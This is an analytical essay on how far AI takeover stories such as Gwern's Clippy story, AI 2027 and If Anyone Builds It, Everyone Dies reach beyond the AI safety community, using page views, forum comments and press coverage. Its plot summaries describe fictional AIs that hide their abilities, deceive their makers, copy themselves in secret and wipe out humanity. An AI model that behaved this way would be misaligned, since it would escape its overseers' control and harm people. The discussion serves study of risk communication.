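# Who Reads AI Takeover Stories: Their Reach Beyond the AI Safety Community

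## What takeover stories are and what it means to reach outsiders

A takeover story is a narrative, short or book-length, in which an AI system gains control over humanity, written to show how this could happen. Most science fiction mainly needs a good plot, but the writer of a takeover story also claims that each step is plausible, and usually expects readers to attack the weak ones. Most of these writers are AI safety researchers, former employees of AI companies, or bloggers close to both. LessWrong, a web forum where people have argued about the dangers of AI since the late 2000s, has a tag for the genre called *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. The tag collects nearly fifty posts, the oldest from September 2020, but it is applied loosely enough to include a newspaper article about a British prime minister.

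### Three stories

Three works have spread widely enough to be worth following in detail. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022), describes a training run that goes wrong overnight. A researcher at a fictional technology giant starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. The program being trained finds old web text about "Clippy", an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It breaks out through a badly coded website, buys computing power with stolen cryptocurrency, spreads to a billion devices and wipes out humanity within about a month. Gwern published the story on his own website in March 2022, with an annotated bibliography of real machine learning papers.

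*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario published on its own website on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the team's text to make it more engaging. In the plot, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027, China steals its best model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

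The third work is a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2025. Only its middle part is a takeover story; the parts before and after it argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop its development. In the story, a fictional company, Galvanic, sets an AI called Sable to work on mathematics problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when the book came out, but holds back because a proof would draw attention, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story. Sable later tampers with its own smaller successor and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. Humanity dies of what The Spectator's *The end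 is nigh* calls a lab-engineered "mega-cancer".

### Why researchers turned to narrative

All of these authors had plenty of arguments as well as stories. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier traces the core of MIRI's case to blog posts and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008, more than a decade before the stories. The case is that an AI that is good at AI research could improve itself past human control, and that whatever goals it ended up with would probably leave no room for people.

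One motive for writing takeover stories is to find gaps in one's own thinking, whether or not the stories reach an audience. Kokotajlo and colleagues found claims about the future "frustratingly vague", and thought that describing the whole picture would make them notice questions they had missed. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, gives an example from the drafting of a later scenario. The team wanted the United States and China to agree in the story to pause AI development. When they tried to write the scene, they saw that neither country could check on the other, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the plot. They would probably have missed this gap in an abstract proposal for a pause.

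An author who gives concrete details also risks being wrong in public. Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to a scenario for 2022–2026 that he posted in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* covers what that scenario got wrong as well as what it got right.

The other motive is to influence the reader. Gwern said the Clippy story "may help stretch your imagination". The forum post *AI Fables* argues that grasping a danger intuitively can matter as much as knowing the facts. Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would make a three-to-five-year timeline feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

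MIRI was more pessimistic when it turned to the public. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match what its makers intend. By 2024 the institute had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. MIRI (2024) named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, followed by the advisers they trust and the general public, and listed a short book for general readers among its projects.

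The three works had different aims, so it would be unfair to hold them all to the same standard of outreach. Gwern's text is full of in-jokes about neural networks and is written for readers who get them. The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, with the hope of a "broad conversation." Only the book was meant from the start to persuade outsiders.

Stories can distort people's judgment of what is likely, as the storytellers themselves admit. People rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead its writers to overestimate its likelihood, and readers are presumably no less susceptible. A forum post, *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a related "good-story bias": people who get their sense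 of the future from films and novels will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good plot. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables and the Sable story where a reader should expect evidence, and so may persuade readers without informing them.

### Who counts as an insider

Insiders are members of the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations, funders and forum readers who already treat catastrophe from AI as a serious problem. An outsider is someone who did not belong to that community before reading or watching a takeover story.

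Insiders do not all agree with one another or with the stories. Collier, who takes the danger seriously, thought the book's arguments unsound and reports that most researchers in the field doubt MIRI's picture of a single AI that suddenly surpasses everyone. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* does not accept the book's thesis but still recommends it to a lay audience. A story can therefore change insiders' minds too, but not about whether the subject deserves attention.

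The line between the AI safety community and outsiders is blurred, including at AI companies. *Book Review*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly before co-founding OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major backer. An executive at such a company may well be both an insider and a decision-maker, meaning anyone whose position lets them change AI policy or an AI company's conduct.

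Journalists and political staff are also hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Kokotajlo's team runs a four-hour role-playing exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, past players include congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reporter who has taken part already has some familiarity with the scenario. On the same page, the project thanks Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI companies' claims, for reviewing the text before publication.

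Some outsiders find takeover stories through insiders' newsletters. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in academic social science and national security who does not identify with the community and had thought little about AI risk. This reader is an outsider under the definition above, but reads Astral Codex Ten and picked up the book because Alexander had reviewed it. Someone who didn't subscribe to that newsletter might never have opened the book.

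### From exposure to action

*Reach* means the number and kind of people who encounter a story, not how many of them finish it, believe it or act on it. Most disputes about influence come from confusing the two. UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm*, a summary of a standard model from health campaigning, divides how people process a persuasive message into attention, comprehension and acceptance. Adding exposure at the start and action at the end gives five steps: being exposed to a story, reading it through, understanding it, changing one's mind, and acting.

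The usual measures of exposure are page views, unique users and copies sold. A page view is counted each time a web page loads, so a reader who visits four times adds at least four. A unique user is a browser or device counted once regardless of how often it returns, so someone who uses both a phone and a laptop counts as two. Neither measure shows who the reader is. Sales records show at most who bought the book, and a buyer may have bought it to support it. For example, the forum post *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked sympathisers to order early because it mattered that policymakers and the public read the book. These counts also leave out the audience for *retellings*, which are articles, videos and talks that pass a story on to people who may never open the original.

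Finding out whether people read to the end is harder. Video platforms record watch hours, the total time a video played across all viewers. But a thousand watch hours can come from 1,500 people who each watched for forty minutes or from 60,000 who each watched for one minute, and a video can play with nobody watching. Printed books normally have no equivalent measure.

Measuring whether readers understood a story requires a survey with questions about its content, and few people run one. The common substitute is comments and reviews, which come from unusually engaged readers. Even these readers can have trouble understanding: the semi-outsider could not find the book's argument for why an AI would want to survive, and Transformer complained of technical terms that the authors never properly explain. The title of *AI 2027* could also mislead readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note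 "to prevent misunderstandings," explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Traffic figures don't show how many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction.

Surveys are also the usual evidence for changed minds. A poll taken only after people have read a story cannot distinguish those it convinced from those who chose it because they already agreed. Polling the whole public before and after publication doesn't settle the question either, because AI is in the news every week and opinion might have shifted anyway. The difficulty of showing that a particular story caused a change in belief or policy is the problem of *attribution*. The best way to address it is to randomly assign some people to read the story and others not to, though such an experiment includes only people who agreed to read, not those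 who would have scrolled past. The semi-outsider's review is useful here because it lists beliefs from before and after the book. The reviewer went from considering extinction from AI "far-fetched" to being "really just not sure" about it, which is a real change, but in only one person.

Evidence that a story prompted action consists mostly of public statements, along with votes, donations and career changes. A politician who mentions a story has at least heard of it, but may be using it to support a view they already held. Private influence leaves no public statement, so counting public remarks can underestimate a story's influence as well as overestimate it. Self-reports have similar problems. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) reports that two people credited the role-playing exercise with a career change. This is the organisers' account of what players told them, and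 it concerns the exercise, not the written scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an audience can shrink between opening a story and acting on it. Suppose a website logs 1,000,000 page views for a story, and each visitor loads the page 2.5 times on average. That makes 400,000 people. If 15% of them read to the end, 60,000 remain, and if two-thirds of those understand the main claim, 40,000 remain. If 70% of that group already agreed with the claim, the other 12,000 could still be persuaded. If the story persuades a quarter of them, 3,000 people change their minds, and if 1% of those do something about it, 30 people act.

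The result depends heavily on the 70%. If it were 30% and everything else stayed the same, the result would be 7,000 changed minds. Website analytics do not record the actual share. The steps also need not happen in order. A legislator can act on an aide's two-page summary without ever visiting the site, and the calculation then misses the most important reader.

### Preaching to insiders, or reaching people with power

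One view is that takeover stories mostly circulate among people who already agree with them. The stories start on forums and newsletters that insiders read, insiders praise and fund them, and the resulting numbers look like public interest. When Austin Chen approved the AI Futures Project's appeal for funds, he called the project one of the most hyped efforts "in my circles". A reader of the project's blog asked who the intended audience was and remarked that nobody there ran a branch of government. People who hold this view can also point out that insiders are poor judges of how a story strikes anybody else. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* declined to predict the book's success with newcomers for roughly that reason.

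The opposing view is that who reads these stories matters more than how many do, because a small number of people decide AI policy and some of them have been listening. The book's endorsers include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The AI Futures Project lists the policy writer Dean Ball among those who responded well to *AI 2027* despite holding quite different views. Insiders may also pass the stories on to outsiders. MIRI regards its technical readers as the people most likely to convince others, and one donor to the AI Futures Project was glad to have something to share with friends, family and colleagues. But endorsements are weaker evidence of reach than they look, because endorsers normally get a book from its authors or publisher before it goes on sale. Their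 names are better evidence of whom the authors could contact than of how far the story spread on its own.

Both views can be true of the same story. Nine-tenths of its readers could be insiders while the remaining tenth includes a senator. It could also reach decision-makers without reaching outsiders, if those decision-makers were already insiders, as some AI company executives are.

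## The Clippy story and circulation through forums and link-sharing sites

Gwern's Clippy story began as a reply in a discussion thread, and it still opens like one, with "It might help to imagine a hard takeoff scenario". A hard takeoff is a jump from ordinary software to an unstoppable AI within hours or days. Gwern wanted to show one that relied only on machine learning techniques already known in 2022. He published the story as a separate post on LessWrong on 9 March 2022, and later moved all but the opening paragraphs to his website, leaving a link.

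Gwern's story page links to discussions on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, two sections of Reddit, and Hacker News, which had two threads. Most of these sites have close ties to the AI safety community. The Effective Altruism Forum shares many members with LessWrong. One of the Reddit sections is for readers of Scott Alexander's old blog, and the other is for "rational" fiction, a genre that Yudkowsky helped popularise with a Harry Potter novel. Only Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, is read mostly by people outside the AI safety community, and most of its readers are programmers. In October 2022, a podcast that reads out LessWrong posts added a 65-minute audio version of the story.

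Further afield, there is less evidence of the story circulating. A post titled *Clippy²* shared it on Scanalyst, a small forum hosted by John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk. The post quoted long extracts and urged people to read the whole story, and it got three likes.

### Was it viral?

The story was a hit on LessWrong. In a list of posts from 6 to 9 March, it has 408 points, while the runner-up, an essay called *We're already in AI takeoff*, has 145 (LessWrong, 2022). These scores don't show how many people liked each post, because established members' votes count for more than one point each, and people can keep voting for years. The comment counts are much closer, with 120 for the story and 119 for the essay.

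*Gwern.net Website Traffic*, published on Gwern's own website, gives a better idea of the story's wider reach. It reports half-yearly figures from Google Analytics, which counts page loads and records which site a visitor came from. The figures for visits from other sites cover his whole website, not just the story.

| Half-year | Page views of the story | Page views of the whole site | Visits from Hacker News | Visits from LessWrong |
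|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 – January 2022 | not yet published | 485,524 | 35,324 | under 1,229 |
| January – July 2022 | 24,352 (second to the homepage) | 488,337 | 35,692 | 3,342 |
| July 2022 – January 2023 | at most 8,750 (outside the top eleven) | 428,783 | 17,177 | 1,951 |
| January – July 2023 | 14,992 (third) | 466,128 | 20,888 | 3,389 |

These add up to between 39,000 and 48,000 page views in the story's first sixteen months. The number of people must be lower, though the count leaves out those who read the full text on LessWrong before Gwern moved it, only listened to the audio, or blocked tracking in their browser, as many programmers probably do.

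That is a large audience for a technical short story with an annotated bibliography, but it is hard to call the story viral by the standards of Gwern's website. A site of machine-generated anime faces that he put up as a joke in 2019 quickly drew more than a million visits, mostly from China. A link from the gossip site Gawker to an old web archive he hosted brought over 400,000 visitors. His page of fiction written by the language model GPT-3 had 156,716 page views in the second half of 2020, over six times as many as the Clippy story had in its best half-year. His list of small improvements in everyday life also had more, with 37,467 in the six months before the story came out. The story did not noticeably raise the site's overall traffic, which went from an average of 2,667 page views a day to 2,697.

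So the story went viral on LessWrong and did respectably elsewhere.

After dropping out of the top pages in late 2022, the story returned to third place in early 2023. By then ChatGPT was famous, and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had alarmed users with threats and declarations of love. Someone posted the story on Hacker News again, and commenters there read it with those chatbots in mind. One pointed out that the internet was now full of people arguing about whether chatbots are intelligent agents, which is the sort of text that sets off the disaster in the story. News about real AI systems most likely led people to the story. Anyone who grew more worried about AI after reading it in early 2023 had probably also been reading about Bing, which makes it harder to attribute that worry to the story.

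### Where the readers came from

Referral figures, though only a rough check on how many readers were insiders, suggest that most of the Clippy story's traffic didn't come directly from the two best-known insider sites. LessWrong sent 3,342 visits to Gwern's whole site in the first half of 2022, and Alexander's blog sent 1,269. Even if all of those visits had been to the Clippy story, they would account for less than a fifth of its page views.

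This is weaker evidence of outside reach than it looks. Analytics software often can't tell where a visitor came from, and many insiders find links on Twitter or visit Gwern's site out of habit. Hacker News sent ten times as many visitors as LessWrong in that half-year, but it had sent almost the same number in the half-year before the story existed. Some of its visitors may also have come from a separate discussion there about the design of Gwern's website, since his page on that subject drew 20,883 views. It is unclear how many of the 35,692 visits from Hacker News went to the story.

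The comments give a little evidence about who read the story. The LessWrong commenters had been sharing jokes for years. Some of the busiest helped run the forum, and another worked at MIRI. The top comment was a long parody arguing, for the benefit of any AI that might later read the page, that a real AI was more likely to become CelestAI, the ruler of a virtual pony world in a well-known piece of fan fiction. Someone replied that the joke had finally got them to read the original.

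Newcomers also commented. One, "fairly new to this site", compared the prose to that of the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. On Hacker News, a commenter who had clearly never come across Gwern before called him "a weird dude", partly as a compliment, looked up his past clients and advised taking him with a grain of salt. Another was astonished that anyone took superintelligence seriously. The last two are probably outsiders by the definition used here, and neither gave any sign that the story had changed their mind.

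### What readers objected to, and what they couldn't follow

The story links almost every step of its plot to a real paper or incident to make the plot credible. This impressed some readers. One said the number of links produced "mild existential terror" and took each link as evidence that the plot was feasible.

Readers who knew the papers were more critical. One LessWrong commenter had read many of them and still could not work out how the fictional AI was built. The story describes an evolutionary search that produces programs, which then learn by themselves, but the commenter couldn't tell how many layers of learning there were or which of them was "HQU", the program that becomes Clippy. This matters to the story because if HQU is one of a vast number of short trial runs, it might lose everything it has learned about the world when the run ends, and it would never have time to plot anything.

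Others complained about the story's links. One called them a Gish gallop, a debating trick in which a speaker makes so many weak points that nobody has time to answer them all. Another objected that the story cites MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to support the idea that a neural network can learn to search through possible moves internally, when MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. A third commenter replied that the network is trained to predict the results of that search, so it may well learn some searching of its own. That exchange was more useful than the larger argument about the Gish gallop, which turned into a long dispute over whether "plausible" means more or less likely than "possible". An outsider who had clicked through to see what researchers thought of the story would have had to scroll past all of it.

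A cryptography researcher objected to the scene in which Clippy, the AI, steals its starting money by exploiting a rounding error in a cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The researcher, who worked with such proofs daily, said that practical systems use whole numbers because floating-point numbers, the approximate format in which computers usually store decimals, could turn a one-second calculation into minutes or hours. Gwern replied that he knew using floating-point numbers was a bad idea and had chosen it for that reason, since cryptocurrency developers lose fortunes through bad ideas every week. Both points seem fair, and the plot would work with a different bug. The researcher, who had also written software for supercomputers, thought it absurd that the AI could spread itself over rented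 and hacked machines and run at anything near its original speed. This objection is more serious because the rest of the plot depends on that speed.

The most common complaint on both forums was about the physical world. Readers could accept that Clippy might take over every computer, but not that it could then build things. On Hacker News, one reader gave up around the middle of the week the story covers, because new machines would still need humans to pack and deliver them. On LessWrong, commenters pointed out that power plants need fuel and that killing everyone would leave Clippy to rebuild an economy from rubble before its hardware wore out. Gwern answered that people kept missing the nuclear war and the plagues made to order by biotechnology firms, and that he would have to add a section to make them more obvious. Those events explain how humanity dies, but they leave open who would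 repair the data centres afterwards.

Readers on both sites also asked why an AI pursuing a high score wouldn't hack its own score and stop there. A Hacker News commenter gave the standard answer that an AI with the maximum score would still have reason to destroy anything that might lower it, including people who could switch it off.

Link-sharing sites can bring a takeover story to thousands of programmers, but those readers don't necessarily discuss AI. Some of the discussion on Hacker News had little to do with the plot. A comment comparing humanity to a paperclip maximiser, because it replaces rainforest with cattle farms, led to a large argument about capitalism, libertarianism, Marx and land ownership. Elsewhere a commenter objected to a joke in the opening about a Chinese reviewer's English, and others debated whether an author is responsible for a character's prejudices. One reader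 dismissed the story as a "frenetic buzzword laden tale".

Some readers thought the story might end up in the training data of real AI models. Its AI turns dangerous partly because it has read stories about dangerous AI, and companies train real models on text from the web. A LessWrong commenter found the mechanism implausible but was nervous enough to ask whether Gwern could keep web crawlers off the page and have the Internet Archive delete its copies. Others, on both forums, suggested flooding the web with stories about friendly AI instead.

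### The reading mode

Gwern had noticed that the links could overwhelm people, and asked on LessWrong whether he should print the story twice, first without them and then with them. He wanted to make it easier for newcomers, but he also wanted readers to think at first that the story was "super fake and made up technobabble", and then discover the real papers behind it. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, guessed that for every person who read both versions, ten would only skim, but he thought the idea sounded fun.

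Gwern's solution was "reader mode", in which the page opens as plain text, with links, footnotes and menus hidden. A link appears if the reader's cursor passes over it, and everything becomes visible when the reader scrolls to the end, so they can go back and check the sources. A button for switching the links on and off would not have worked because, according to Gwern, first-time readers almost never use a feature they have to turn on. He also hoped reader mode would suit people who found his website cluttered. One of them told him they never read anything on it because of the links.

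Nobody has published figures on how many people reached the end and went back. Gwern suspected he was overestimating the number of "such dedicated readers". A commenter who already knew and liked his website said they had used the mode as intended, and Gwern replied that he was shedding tears of joy, which suggests he hadn't heard this often. The Scanalyst post told its readers how to reveal all the links from the start, which spoils the surprise.

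Reader mode removed the clutter from the page, but readers still had to get past terms like "critical batch size" and "hyperparameter sensitivity" before anything frightening happened. One LessWrong commenter who didn't have time to read the full story asked for a summary and was very grateful when someone wrote one in five sentences. For people like this, a retelling was more useful than any change to the page.

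### Two other forum stories

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. In the story, an AI hides its real aims from the company that built it, secretly copies itself elsewhere, and uses war and engineered disease to get rid of human resistance. The plot is fairly similar to Gwern's, but Clymer writes in plain prose and doesn't expect readers to recognise the names of research papers. He posted the story on X as well as on LessWrong, and it spread there and in video form.

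A story on X can reach people who have never heard of LessWrong because someone they follow shared it. But its readership is easy to overestimate, because X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen. The view count for a long story therefore mostly measures how many people saw its opening lines. Gwern's page views are a stricter measure, since a person at least had to click. Comparing the two directly would exaggerate the readership of stories on X.

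Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* had a much smaller audience. He posted it on LessWrong in August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation. It describes the years 2022 to 2026 one by one and stops before any AI seizes power, so it is a forecast in story form and only a forerunner of a takeover story. Its few early readers included people at OpenAI, and the company hired him in 2022.

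The essay may have helped Kokotajlo get the job, but he had already been working on AI forecasting for years, and OpenAI might have hired him without it. Even if it did help, it didn't need to reach outsiders to do so, since people at an AI company who read forecasts on LessWrong already know the subject. Still, it is the only one of these three forum stories with even a plausible link to a specific decision by a powerful organisation, and page views would not have revealed that link. The Clippy story had tens of thousands of page views but no publicly known effect of this kind.

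The main benefit of that small readership may have come later, through Kokotajlo. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was both a former insider and someone whose old predictions people could check. Few journalists would have had a reason to call him about an obscure forum post in 2021, but they had several reasons by April 2025, when he and his colleagues published its successor, *AI 2027*.

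## The AI 2027 website, the press and podcasts

Some reporters already knew Kokotajlo when *AI 2027* came out, because The New York Times and other outlets had covered his break with OpenAI. His co-authors brought other contacts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises policymakers in both American parties. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting project at the think tank RAND, and Romeo Dean helped lead an AI safety student group at Harvard.

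Scott Alexander probably had the largest personal following. He had volunteered on the writing and publicity since October, and he announced the scenario on his blog. He doesn't usually go on podcasts, but he went on one with Kokotajlo, hoping that his "celebrity" would make people listen to his co-author. He compared himself to a concerned Hollywood actor sitting next to an expert on famine. He is known mostly to people who read long blog posts about AI, many of whom are already insiders, so the scenario could only reach beyond them if other people passed it on.

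### A website instead of a forum post

Gwern's story and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay both first appeared on LessWrong, where a newcomer sees them alongside vote counts and long arguments between regulars. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, built a separate website for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, that the scenario runs to about 50 pages and that statistics beside the text change as the reader scrolls through the months. *AI 2027* also comes as a PDF, a recording and a video. It puts most of its technical support in footnotes and separate research pages, whereas Gwern linked almost every step of his plot in the text and then had to find a way to hide the links.

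Lightcone guesses that its design work deserves about 30% of the credit for the project's impact, and gives the rest to Alexander and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Lightcone received around $100,000 for the work, which it says did not cover its staff's time. The whole project cost roughly $750,000.

Lightcone's main evidence is that other groups have since asked it for similar websites. Those requests show that the groups admired the design or wanted similar success for their own reports, but not that the design brought in readers. A fairer test would have sent half the visitors to a plain page of text, then compared how long the two sets of visitors stayed and how many shared the link.

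The website's design impressed at least one outside reader. In *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a blogger at the UCSF NeuroAI Lab linked to the website and called its design "amazing", but did not say whether the forecast was any good.

The design can't have directly affected people who only heard about the scenario on the radio or in a video. If Lightcone's own estimates are right, those people outnumber the website's users by about twenty to one. The design may still have helped indirectly, because a polished website with pages of supporting research could make journalists take the forecast more seriously. Even so, 30% seems high if much of the impact came through retellings.

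### Journalists as readers and carriers

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, visited the team's office in Berkeley the week before the launch and watched Kokotajlo draw the expected milestones on a whiteboard. His column described the plot in some detail, including the Chinese spies and the AI that threatens to go rogue. The Star in Malaysia also ran the column, as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

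Roose's column gave readers several reasons to distrust the story. He called some of the group's views extreme and mentioned its ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has warned about AI for years. He quoted Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". Roose himself doubted that an AI with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up everything else it needed, but he thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing.

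Roose had also spoken to Kokotajlo the year before, when Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Roose might not have visited the office of a stranger with an equally good scenario, or written the column, so the coverage is weaker evidence that stories in general can get into the press.

Podcasts came next. Kokotajlo and colleagues joked after a few weeks that they had received invitations from "something like a million podcasts", and listed the ones they had done so far. The audiences of these shows differ a lot:

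- **Dwarkesh Patel** interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander for over two and a half hours. His audience is technical enough that Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* carried an advertisement addressed to AI researchers and engineers, and the interview ended with Alexander's advice on blogging.
- **Hard Fork**, a New York Times technology podcast, has Roose as one of its two hosts, so some of its listeners had presumably read his column.
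- **Lawfare** put out its episode on 15 April. In it, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, discussed the scenario for an audience interested in law and security. Some of those listeners probably work in government, which would matter more than their number.
- **Glenn Beck** is a conservative talk-radio host. Few of his listeners are likely to read LessWrong, so of these four shows his is the best candidate for reaching outsiders in bulk.

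The team gave a view count only for the Patel interview, whose audience was probably the closest to the AI safety community. There is no comparable figure for how many people heard Beck's interview or how many of them kept listening.

Other hosts and writers challenged the scenario. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker seriously, doubted on their podcast that an AI could manipulate people as easily as some fear. Silver argued that good players can resist manipulation, and Konnikova replied that this is easier at a poker table, where everyone knows the others are out to get them. Azeem Azhar, who writes a technology newsletter, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The team answered that the largest AI systems grow about fourfold each year, so that increase would cause a delay of a few months at most.

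These critics disputed how fast the story would happen and which parts of it were realistic, while Farhadi complained that there was little reason to believe the forecast at all. The first kind of criticism is more useful to the authors, who had asked for it and offered to bet with sceptics, but it comes more easily from people who already take the subject fairly seriously.

The conservative columnist Ross Douthat brought the scenario back to The New York Times six weeks after the launch. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about superintelligence and what it would mean for ordinary people. The interview aired on his new podcast on 15 May, and the paper also printed an edited transcript. On 16 May, in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, Douthat (2025) gave newsletter subscribers three reasons to take the forecast seriously. The Times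 published an article the same day arguing that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive soon.

The blogger at the University of California posted the interview and the opposing article after receiving both from a colleague. Someone put a copy of the transcript on a computer science server at the University of Maryland, and someone else reposted the newsletter on a personal blog. Audience figures rarely include small-scale sharing like this. But adding up the audiences of Roose's column, Hard Fork and Douthat's podcast would count many people two or three times, because all three belong to the same newspaper.

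### How many people visited the website

The team gave the early figures a few weeks after the launch. Lightcone published totals for 2025 late that year, in an appeal for donations.

| What was counted | Figure | Period | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | almost 1 million | first few weeks | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Views of the Patel interview | 166,000 | first few weeks | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
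| Unique users of the website | about 5 million | April to late 2025 | Lightcone |
| Page views | about 10 million | April to late 2025 | Lightcone |
| Time spent on the website | 745,423 hours | April to late 2025 | Lightcone |

Elsewhere in the same appeal, Lightcone said that *AI 2027* had more than 9 million views. This is probably consistent with "about 10 million", since both figures seem to be page views and a total of 9.6 million, for example, would fit both. The figure of 5 million unique users is closer to the number of people, though some people used more than one device and were counted more than once.

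Some of the users may have been AI agents, programs that browse the web on someone's behalf. Lightcone warned that these agents had made Google Analytics less reliable, and thought the increase it showed in LessWrong's traffic was about double the real one. If Lightcone also used Google Analytics for *AI 2027*, those figures are probably too high, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Even if the real figures were half as large, this would be a huge audience for a takeover story. The Clippy story had fewer than 50,000 page views in its first sixteen months, and *AI 2027* had roughly two hundred times as many in about half the time. *AI 2027* also had slightly more users in 2025 than all of LessWrong, which had 4.2 million.

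If almost a million people came in the first few weeks and about 5 million had come by late 2025, roughly four-fifths of those users arrived later. Roose's column and the early podcasts could have sent these later users directly only if they found that coverage months afterwards. Douthat's interview, the news that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario, and popular YouTube videos all came after the first rush. Lightcone's yearly totals don't show how much each of these contributed. The early coverage may have mattered mainly because it got the attention of the people who later retold the scenario.

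The time people spent on the website gives a rough limit on how many read the whole scenario there. The total was 745,423 hours, or about nine minutes for each of the 5 million users. Reading 50 pages at two minutes a page takes 100 minutes, so those hours would allow about 450,000 complete readings, or one for every eleven users. The true number must be lower, because some of the hours came from people who left after a few minutes. But this estimate leaves out anyone who read the PDF offline or listened to the recording in a podcast app, and fast readers would need less time.

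Lightcone also estimated that 10 million page views would have cost $20 million in online advertising, at about $2 per click. That estimate is too high, because each user loaded two pages on average and an advertiser would normally pay only for the first click. Counting users instead gives about $10 million, which is still more than thirteen times what the project cost. Both figures are meaningful only if a visit of a few minutes is worth $2.

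By 2026, descriptions of the audience had become vaguer. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, described the scenario as "read by millions" in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Given the number of users, millions may have opened it, but the hours make it hard to believe that millions finished it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that *AI 2027* had gone "mega viral", a fair description that doesn't put a number on the audience.

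The team's newsletter is a better sign of lasting interest. Kokotajlo lists over 29,000 subscribers, about one for every 170 people who used the website in 2025, and some subscribers will have signed up for other reasons. That is still a respectable audience for a newsletter about AI forecasting.

### Where the 100 million comes from

Lightcone's largest figure is its best estimate that around 100 million people had read or watched articles, videos and social media posts about *AI 2027*.

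As support, Lightcone mentioned two YouTube videos, with about 9 million and 4 million views, and hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages. The videos account for 13 million views, so the other 87 million would have to come from smaller videos, news stories and social media. Lightcone did not explain how it had added those up. News readers are especially hard to count because newspapers seldom publish how many people opened a particular article, and a paper's total readership includes people who never opened that article.

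The 100 million people in Lightcone's appeal may actually be 100 million views. Elsewhere in the appeal, Lightcone estimated what advertisements on the scenario could have earned at $2 per thousand views. It got about $20,000 for the website alone and about $200,000 when it included views of videos and news articles, which corresponds to about 100 million views in total.

The number of people could be much smaller than the number of views. Someone who read Roose's column, listened to Hard Fork and then watched one of the YouTube videos counts as three views. To use two invented averages, 100 million views would mean about 33 million people if each came across three retellings, or 20 million if each came across five. Adding the website's 5 million users to the total would double-count those who also came across a retelling. The social media views may also include many people who only scrolled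 past.

Lightcone also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since it was asking for about $2 million to keep operating for another year and claiming almost a third of the credit for *AI 2027*. But in its appeal, Lightcone presented the figure as an estimate, and admitted that it thought the scenario's timeline was too short and wasn't certain that all the attention had done good. It had also followed the coverage closely, so it was in a better position than most to guess. Still, 100 million is best treated as a rough upper estimate of views.

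The retellings almost certainly had a larger audience than the original, because the two YouTube videos alone had more views than the website had page views.

### Trying again with AI 2040

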